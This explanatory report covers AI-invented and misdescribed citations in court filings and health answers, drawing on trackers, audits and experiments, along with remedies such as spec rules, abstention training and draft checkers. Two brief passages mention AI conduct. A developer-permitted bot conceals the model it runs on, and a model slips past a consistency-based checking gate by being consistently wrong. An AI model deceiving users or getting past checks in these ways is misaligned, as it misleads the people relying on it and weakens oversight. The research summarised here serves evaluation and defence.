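That is a little over four a day for 2026, up from fewer than three a day for 2025. But Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin was already finding five or six a day by December 2025. Growth may therefore have levelled off this year, although decisions take time to reach the list, so the counts for the latest months will probably rise.

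People who represent themselves are the largest group, with 59% of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill AI counted on 12 October. Lawyers account for 39%. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker, which reached 100 entries the day before the LYC judgment. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of them to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Nearly half of the 100 entries came from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer.

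Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at the lawyers in 114 US cases up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 90% were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. Small firms may have less help with checking. But they also dominate the US profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and that could explain much of the 90%.

None of these numbers is an error rate. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discussed AI use in more than passing and, with some exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database therefore omits invented cases that nobody noticed or that the judge ignored. Lists that cover much the same thing also differ in size. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

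The lists can also include cases that didn't involve AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal, State v. Smith. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief, and the court didn't decide where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the case as an AI incident. Lee warns that inclusion in his tracker doesn't prove that anybody used AI.

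The counts have risen while the models' own error rates have fallen, which is the clearest reason not to read the counts as a rate. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. GPT-3.5 models got about 25% wrong, meaning the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong, and GPT-5.1 got 6.57% wrong. Over roughly the same period, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most of that rise must come from more people using AI and more people looking for its mistakes.

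Even a low error rate per citation can leave many briefs with at least one bad citation. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 would have a 74% chance (1 − 0.9343²⁰) of containing one. At GPT-4o's best error rate, the chance would be 22%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also found that newer models put more citations in each document.

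### Research tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers responded to Mata by selling assistants that search the publishers' databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested those claims with more than 200 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones with the most striking results, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and answers without proper citations as incomplete.

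The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Some figures in the table come from subtraction, and the last column excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
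| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

Ask Practical Law AI usually failed to give a usable answer, and when it did give one, the answer was about twice as likely to be wrong as one from Lexis+ AI, even though the two tools look equally safe in the second column.

LexisNexis could defend its slogan by noting that it promised only that the *linked citations* were free of hallucination, which a system can achieve by linking only to documents in its database. That promise covers whether the cited case exists, but not whether the case supports the answer or whether the answer is true, which Magesh and colleagues also checked. "Nearly zero" is harder to defend against a result of 33%. The companies can fairly object to treating these figures as everyday error rates, because the researchers designed the questions partly to expose weaknesses. The products have also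 changed since 2024.

Retrieval is harder in law than in most subjects because a passage can match the question closely and still have no authority. It may come from another state, or a higher court may have overruled it. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from Planned Parenthood v. Casey. Casey is a real case and did use that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A search that ranks cases by similarity of meaning doesn't account for whether they have been overruled.

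Errors from these tools are still reaching judges. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, a US appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product for lawyers. The remaining 470 entries don't name the tool.

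### Real cases that don't support the claim

An invented case is the easiest kind of error to expose, because a search for it finds nothing. The same search would find a real case that the brief misdescribes. By Demir's count from Charlotin's database, 933 of the 2,203 matters involve a real authority cited for a point it doesn't support.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give a detailed example from Pennsylvania. In Jakes v. Youngblood (2025), a lawyer wrote that the court in Blackwell v. Eskin had "emphasized" that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. Blackwell v. Eskin is a real case, at the volume and page given in the brief, but the court said no such thing in it. To find that out, the opposing side had to read the decision and make sure they hadn't missed a passage, which takes longer than finding one.

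A filing can contain serious errors even if every case it cites is real. For Tolbert v. State, which the Georgia Court of Appeals decided in January 2026, Charlotin lists false quotations, a misrepresented case and an overturned one, but no fabricated cases. The court referred the lawyer to the state bar and ordered further training. In October, a federal court in New York reviewed filings in Mercante v. Tarzia whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

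*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that describing a source accurately isn't enough to justify relying on it. A checker that only looks for a sentence in the cited source would pass it whether the source was a dissent, a lower court's ruling, an agency's web page or a binding statute, even though these don't give a lawyer the same right to rely on it.

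Demir tested one explanation for why models misuse real cases, that they pick the closest available authority when the right one is missing. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case for a holding, the point of law the case decided. With the holding blanked out, models had to choose it from five options or answer "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar holding from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

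Six language models chose a wrong holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% of those passages. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 81%. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of those passages, but it answered "none" for 26% of the passages whose correct holding was on the list.

When Gemini's choice was accepted only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, wrong choices fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%. However, the share of passages sent to a person for review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A lawyer would probably accept that trade, since an unnecessary check takes minutes and a wrong citation can cost thousands of dollars.

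These are fairly cheap models at low reasoning settings, and they had only the passage that cited the case. They would presumably perform better with the text of the cited decision. Still, the test suggests what may happen when a search fails to find the right decision but returns several that look similar.

Automatic checking helps catch misdescribed cases, but not enough to replace reading the cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson put errors into excerpts from old appeal briefs, added some false case descriptions written by models, and had GPT-5 look for the errors by searching legal databases. It caught 84.4% of them, including 83.2% of the misdescribed holdings. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. This implies about three in five of its warnings were false by the benchmark's labels, although a few of those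 were real mistakes lawyers had made years earlier.

### Penalties and duties to check

Courts' responses vary widely. Most of the people without lawyers in Charlotin's entries for mid-January 2026 received a warning, though one judge recommended dismissing the case permanently. Lawyers can expect harsher treatment. In the 158 US entries that involve a lawyer and list a dollar amount, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, counting both penalties and the other side's legal fees. One Florida lawyer had to pay $7,000 and speak to bar associations or law students about the experience.

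Judges tend to punish lawyers more for hiding a mistake than for making it. In June 2026, in Lnu v. Blanche, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the brief.

US lawyers were already responsible for whatever they signed, and the Nebraska court repeated in State v. Smith that the duty to verify applies with or without AI. Some courts have now made that duty more explicit. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings, and the State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers.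 The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate about AI use for all filings but decided against it.

A rule requiring disclosure of AI use would probably have missed the LYC error if the prosecutor thought she was only searching the web. Florida's rule covers any false citation, and its second half, "accurately cited", applies to real cases as well as invented ones.

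There is little evidence on whether such duties reduce errors. A National Magazine commentary, *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026), argues that no institutional response in Canada has "slowed the curve". Canadian courts and tribunals flagged fictitious citations in 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 by mid-April 2026, a pace of about 180 a year. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson likewise conclude from the growing number of US filings with such errors that sanctions haven't solved the problem.

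The counts show that these measures haven't ended the problem, but they don't prove that the measures had no effect. AI use was growing at the same time, so the total might have risen faster without them. A better test would compare random samples of filings from courts that adopted a rule and courts that didn't, before and after the change. Florida's rule is only six months old, so it is early for such a test.

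A duty to verify also helps least with people who don't have lawyers, who file most of the invented and misdescribed cases. They often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and few can pay for Westlaw or Lexis. CourtListener, a free archive, will often show them whether a US case exists. But to find out whether the case supports their argument, they have to read and understand it, which is usually what they had asked the chatbot to do.

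## Medicine: correct models, unsupported statements and patients' decisions

A patient may act on a chatbot's answer, by taking a tablet or deciding not to call an ambulance, before anyone else sees it. If the answer does harm, the cause may never come to light. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) points out that such harm leaves no record outside the company's own platform, and that users have no channel for reporting it. In law, by contrast, opposing lawyers read what is filed and courts publish their decisions, which allowed Charlotin to build a database of invented cases.

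Medical answers also depend on facts about the person asking. The usual dose of a drug may suit most adults but be too high for someone with poor kidneys. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, therefore asks whether a cited source exists and supports the claim, whether it suits the user's circumstances, and what the user intends to do. A real page can support a claim that is true of patients in general but wrong for the person asking. A chatbot can't allow for a kidney problem if nobody has mentioned it.

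### How well cited pages support medical answers

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, a program built to test whether the sources listed under a medical answer support it. The researchers downloaded 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website, which is for patients; UpToDate, a reference work for doctors; and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and the researchers asked five systems for a short answer and a list of sources for each of the 1,200 questions.

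GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every page the answer cited. A statement counted as supported if at least one page backed it, even if the link to that page appeared elsewhere in the answer. A reader who opens only the link beside each sentence could therefore find fewer statements supported.

| System | Links that worked | Statements supported | Responses fully supported |
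|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The four systems without search had to recall web addresses from memory, and between 77% and 92% of their responses lacked full support. With search, 46% of GPT-4's responses still lacked full support. This was partly because it gave no sources in more than 20% of all its responses, although the prompt asked for them. If those all counted as unsupported, at least 68% of the responses with sources had full support.

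The sources cited by GPT-4 with search fully supported nearly 80% of its responses to questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its responses to questions from r/AskDocs, which are closer to what patients type.

Three doctors independently labelled 284 pairs of statement and source, and the GPT-4 judge matched their majority verdict 88% of the time. Wu and colleagues compare this with an average agreement of about 85% between two doctors. That comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority of three is steadier than any one doctor. The judge agreed with individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, and the doctors agreed with one another 83% to 88% of the time, so the judge was about as good as a fourth doctor would have been. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with search that the judge had found unsupported, and they agreed with the judge on 105.

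### AI Overviews on health questions

Those five systems date from January 2024. For a newer audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of them.

The researchers used HallOumi, a public program from Oumi, to check statements against their cited pages. It rated 47.1% of the cited statements it could check as supported. The program was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, it rated 54 as supported, while people rated 67 as supported. Correcting for its mistakes raises the estimate to 56.7%, but the plausible range is wide (45% to 69%) because the correction depends on that one small sample. A fifth of all the statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case,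 a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

This is far below the 89% support that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches. The two studies used different judges and different questions. Half of the health questions were at least 31 words long, and many needed answers with several parts.

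HealthBench also has doctor-written lists of what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. GPT-4.1 marked the overviews against these lists. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half the statements were false. The lists also suit the longer answers that chatbots give, which puts a short overview at a disadvantage.

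Two results are easier to interpret. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer might make, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them. One such claim is that a patient should have a drug's blood level tested every two weeks, even though the drug could become toxic within days. Of the overviews on 413 emergency questions, 94.9% sent the user for care with suitable urgency, which is a good result, but about 21 did not.

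Accuracy had no relation to how well the cited pages supported an overview's statements. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness together, and those with sources scored 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write largely from memory, or may find matching pages after it has written the answer, but they can't tell which from their data. Either way, a patient can learn very little from the links about whether the advice is right. Links were also missing most often on high-risk questions, where a patient might want them. Of the overviews on those questions, 17.6% cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions.

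Google's objection to Oumi's audit, that benchmark questions don't resemble real searches, also applies here to some extent. The researchers partly addressed it by repeating their analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer. The main results held, although overviews without sources became rarer and were less concentrated among high-risk questions.

Chatbots also have a worrying record in tests by doctors. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases that draws on the judgement of 29 specialists and other doctors. The share of responses that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. Klaus and MacCarthy write that GPT-5.5's healthcare responses carry this risk "almost one in ten times", but the benchmark's cases aren't a random sample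 of what people ask. No patient acted on these responses either, and what patients do with an answer matters as much as how accurate the model is.

### What gets lost between the model and the patient

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

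One group talked to GPT-4o, another to Llama 3, and a third to Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. An answer counted as identifying the problem if it named at least one condition from a list drawn up by four other doctors.

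The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and searched the conversations for the conditions the models had suggested. These checks can show at what stage the right answer was lost.

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
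| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The second row is, on average, about 26 percentage points lower than the first. To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant added further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which did little to prompt the model to suggest other causes. A doctor would have asked follow-up questions, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

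The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave someone in Britain an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

An even larger loss, of at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This was only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

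The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies that it named one in at most about 48% of its answers. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Around 43% of participants chose correctly, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

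The 95% for models working alone is a slightly unfair target, because a doctor had already chosen the facts in each scenario and written them down clearly, which is a good part of making a diagnosis. But developers often rely on such tests before a release, and Bean and colleagues show that the tests predict little about how well people do when using the model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Tests with a language model playing the patient did not predict people's results well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants.

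All three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions and commit to the most likely cause, and either change would narrow the gap. The scenarios were also hypothetical and mostly about familiar illnesses, which the NHS website covers very well. A chatbot could be more useful to someone with a rare disease. More medical knowledge alone wouldn't have helped these participants much in naming the condition, because the models already named a relevant one in nearly every case when given the whole scenario. It might have helped more with choosing what to do, which the models working alone got right only a little over half the time.

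### Trust in low-accuracy answers

People may accept bad suggestions because bad medical answers read much like good ones. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where patients ask doctors questions. The researchers had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

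In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people judged answers without being told the source.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

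The low-accuracy answers scored slightly above the doctors' on every measure, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. People were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as to follow a doctor's.

This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because "low accuracy" doesn't always mean wrong. Each doctor answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether a response was accurate, and three maybes and a yes were enough to put the response in the low group. The doctors also knew that they were rating AI. When Shekar and colleagues had six other doctors rate the answers without knowing who wrote them, they rated the AI and the HealthTap doctors about equally accurate. Some of the 44% may therefore have been reasonable answers.

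The doctors' replies were also a weak standard for comparison. Many were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. Clear prose helps patients when the content is right, but here it led participants to trust the weaker answers nearly as much as the better ones.

### Assistants for doctors

Doctors are better able to use an imperfect answer. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands say they compare a model's output with what they already know, ask the model further questions, and check the quality of its sources. One Dutch doctor prefers Perplexity because it shows where its answers come from.

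Doctors in the United States send more than a million questions a day to OpenEvidence, a tool made for clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 of those questions. The doctors judged answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote which. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three models with web search: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

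OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. On accuracy, it won about 41% of its comparisons, lost about 17% and tied the rest. Its lead was smaller on HealthBench questions and among doctors who had no OpenEvidence account.

There are good reasons for caution, which Feng and colleagues mostly acknowledge. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it. The typical comparison took about two minutes, enough time for an expert to form a preference but not to look up every claim. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was in source quality, but in the main analysis the doctors saw the answers without citations, so they must have judged the sources by what the text mentioned or how authoritative it sounded. The ratings followed a similar pattern in a smaller group that did see the citations.

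Another study found the opposite, with general assistants ahead of OpenEvidence on several measures. It involved 12 doctors from one institution, and its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT account. In each study, the kind of tool that had supplied the questions did better. This might be bias, but doctors may also take different problems to different tools, and each tool may be better at the problems it usually gets.

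The benefit of giving a model the right document is clearer. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, GPT-4o answered 130 neurology questions four times each. It was correct 60% of the time from memory and 87% of the time with guideline documents, and the share of plainly wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%. The researchers marked the answers against guidelines from the same neurology society, so this is close to the best case for retrieval. A hospital can create similar conditions by choosing the documents in advance, but a patient searching the web can't.

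Even doctors don't necessarily make better decisions when they're given better answers. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Changing how answers are presented may help. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that breaks an answer into single claims and links each to a guideline. It cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations in this form substantially more than ones with conventional explanations. More trust isn't the same as better judgement, but doctors who can see the guideline behind each claim at least have a practical way to find bad claims.

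### A question about a drug interaction

One of the HealthTap questions concerned an elderly person who took lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, two drugs for high blood pressure, and had a pacemaker that "performs 87%" of their heartbeats. The questioner asked whether medical cannabis that was high in cannabidiol and low in THC, the intoxicating compound, would interact badly with the drugs or the pacemaker.

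GPT-3 replied that research on the combination was limited, that cannabis can interact with other medicines and with medical devices, and that the person should consult a healthcare provider. The doctor also reported a lack of trial data, but first corrected the question's assumption that a pacemaker performs heartbeats. A pacemaker sends a small electrical pulse when it detects no contraction within a set time.

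A current assistant would probably write more and add links. Here is an invented answer, split into its statements.

| Statement | What the patient can check | What needs a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide both lower blood pressure. | The leaflet that comes with each drug | Whether this patient's blood pressure is already low |
| Cannabis products can lower it further and cause dizziness. | Whether the cited page says so, and whether it is about cannabidiol or THC, and at what dose | How dangerous a fall would be for this patient |
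| No trial has tested this combination. | Whether a recent review says so, though a single page can't prove that no trial exists | How to decide without one |
| The pacemaker sends a pulse only when the heart doesn't beat in time. | A hospital's or manufacturer's page on pacemakers | What the 87% says about this patient's heart |
| A low dose should be safe. | Nothing, since no page is about this patient | The whole statement |

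The patient can check most of the first four statements in perhaps fifteen minutes if the answer has a manageable number of links, but it may have too many. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health answers from ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews, found that answers about medication cited 44.2 sources on average. A few enormous ChatGPT answers raised that average, and the typical number was closer to ten. The two drug leaflets are a better place to start than the first links in a long list.

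The patient wants to act on the last statement, and good links for the other four can make it look better supported than it is. Whether it is correct for this patient depends on the dose, the patient's blood pressure and kidney function, and any other medicines, none of which the question mentions. If the patient takes a third drug that interacts with cannabidiol, the advice could be dangerous even if every citation is accurate. A pharmacist would ask about all of this before answering, so the patient should bring the pharmacist the cannabis product and a full list of medicines, including any bought without a prescription.

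## What makes answers more dependable, and how to check one

Developers can try to prevent bad answers when they write rules for a model, when they train it, when it cites pages, and after it drafts a reply. Each remedy stops some errors, but it usually also prevents some correct answers or takes extra time.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, an assistant that isn't sure enough should look the matter up, hedge, or explain that it can't answer with confidence. It should also leave out any uncertain detail that the answer doesn't need.

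One of OpenAI's examples uses MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a computer calculates from text. OpenAI accepts an answer from memory for the word "hello", because that hash appears all over the web. For "gremlin", the assistant should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A DOI is similar, because nobody can reliably work one out from an article's title. A model that hasn't learned a particular DOI should look it up or omit it.

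Anthropic has a stricter standard on lying but gives less specific guidance on wording. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should assert only what it believes to be true and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". They also rule out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. A link to a real page can create such an impression if the page doesn't support the sentence it is attached to.

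The companies also differ on what businesses building on their models may change. OpenAI treats honesty towards users as a default that explicit instructions can override, and gives the example of a bot whose developer wants it to hide that it runs on GPT-4. Anthropic lets a business give Claude another name, but does not let the business make Claude deceive users with false information.

An invented reference breaks both companies' general rules because it is a false statement made with unwarranted confidence. But rules against lying probably do little to prevent it, because a model that fills in a likely title usually has no correct one to give instead. The rules about uncertainty are more relevant, but a model can follow them only if it can detect when it is guessing.

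According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the company's rules clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Models don't always follow these documents. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the text-only parts of the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which got the highest score, was also the grader. Most of the Spec isn't about factual accuracy, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

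### Training a model to abstain

OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but doesn't give a number for how much better it is. Whether a model should guess when it is 30% confident depends on that number, so anyone training the model needs it.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added to the four options. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. They tried rewards for "I don't know" ranging from −0.5 to 0.3.

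If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. It should answer only if 2p − 1 is greater than r, or equivalently if p is greater than (1 + r)/2. This works like the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, but here it is applied during training. The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen-3-4B.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
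|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

At a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the break-even point is 25%, which is what blind guessing achieves with four options. Abstaining therefore had no advantage over guessing, and the model never abstained. At a reward of zero, training only made the model worse, because its share of correct answers fell by nearly 10 points while its share of wrong answers stayed about the same.

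At a reward of 0.3, wrong and correct answers both fell by 17 percentage points. The model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that moderate rewards avoid "severe accuracy degradation". Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model scores 38 points per 100 questions both before and after training. If a wrong answer loses three points, the score rises from −17 to 17.

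The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question at a reward of 0.3. Fewer than half its answers were right at the start, so answering everything would have lost points. Unless such a model can identify the questions it can answer correctly, it scores highest by always abstaining.

Open-ended questions were harder because Granite almost never answered a maths problem with "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training, it still didn't abstain, although its correct answers rose from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to abstain before training it with rewards, by randomly replacing 30% of the answers in some training examples with "I don't know". This reduced wrong answers to 26%, from 34% with rewards alone, but correct answers fell to 35%.

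The tests used only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Much larger models may recognise their own guesses better, but Terven and colleagues also found no consistent gain from training with penalties in a model more than three times the size of Qwen-3-4B.

### Citing only what the assistant has opened

A more mechanical remedy is to restrict what a model can cite. The program keeps a list of the pages it has opened in the current conversation, and ordinary code removes any citation to a page that isn't on the list, including any invented article. This is safer than testing links afterwards, as in Rao and colleagues' experiment, because any working page would pass that test.

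The restriction doesn't stop a model from citing the wrong page from the list. It also works properly only if "opened" means that the model received the full text, not just a search snippet. The best source may be one the program can't open, such as a book, a paywalled judgment or a scanned newspaper, and the assistant then has to cite a weaker page or give no source.

Developers can also choose in advance which sources a model searches. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a November 2026 release that lets developers of healthcare products have OpenAI's models search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return cited findings. A good index keeps out forum posts and planted pages. But somebody has to maintain it, and searching it for a question it doesn't cover may return only related material that doesn't answer the question.

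Returning the exact passage mainly saves the reader time. At 240 words a minute, a 3,000-word page takes more than 12 minutes to read, and a 40-word passage takes ten seconds. If the AI Overview about Marley's museum had shown the travel blog's words "six years later" beside its answer of 1987, readers would have seen that the year was calculated. But a short passage can mislead when the next paragraph contradicts it. For example, a news story may quote an official explanation and then report that economists have refuted it. So the passage should come with a few sentences from before and after it and a link to the whole page.

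### Checking a draft before the reader sees it

RARR, which researchers at Google and elsewhere described in 2022, is an early method of checking a draft after it is written. A model turns the statements in the draft into questions, searches the web for answers and compares them with the draft. Where the answers contradict the draft, it makes the smallest edits it can. It also attaches the pages it found as evidence.

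A checker of this kind can correct a false date instead of just flagging it, but it can also introduce an error if the search results are wrong. If a draft correctly dated the museum to 1986 and the search returned the museum's own website, which gives 1987, the checker could change the year to 1987 and add a link that looks reliable.

Most of the newer checkers only flag problems, and their false alarms can waste an editor's time. In Badalova and Mayr's test, nearly half of RefChecker's warnings were right, but about a third of the references were faulty. If only 50 in every 1,000 references were faulty and RefChecker performed as it did in that test, it would catch about 48 of them and flag about 482 good ones, so only one warning in eleven would be right. An editor who keeps finding nothing wrong will probably stop reading the warnings.

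A checker can also share the writer's mistakes. Suppose a draft has 10 errors and the checker usually catches 80% of errors. If the writer and checker err independently, about two errors remain. If both models learned the same mistakes from the same websites, seven might remain. A checker from another developer may help, but it was probably trained on many of the same websites. Giving the checker documents to compare with the draft helps more, if the documents are right.

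Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, shows how a model can pass a check by being consistently wrong. The check is a gate that blocks weakly supported answers. It combines three scores between 0 and 1:

- how far three separate answers to the question agree
- how similar the answer is when the question is reworded
- what share of the answer's main words appear in the supplied text.

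The program averages the three scores, subtracts the average from 1 and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55. This takes at least four answers to each question, which adds to the running cost.

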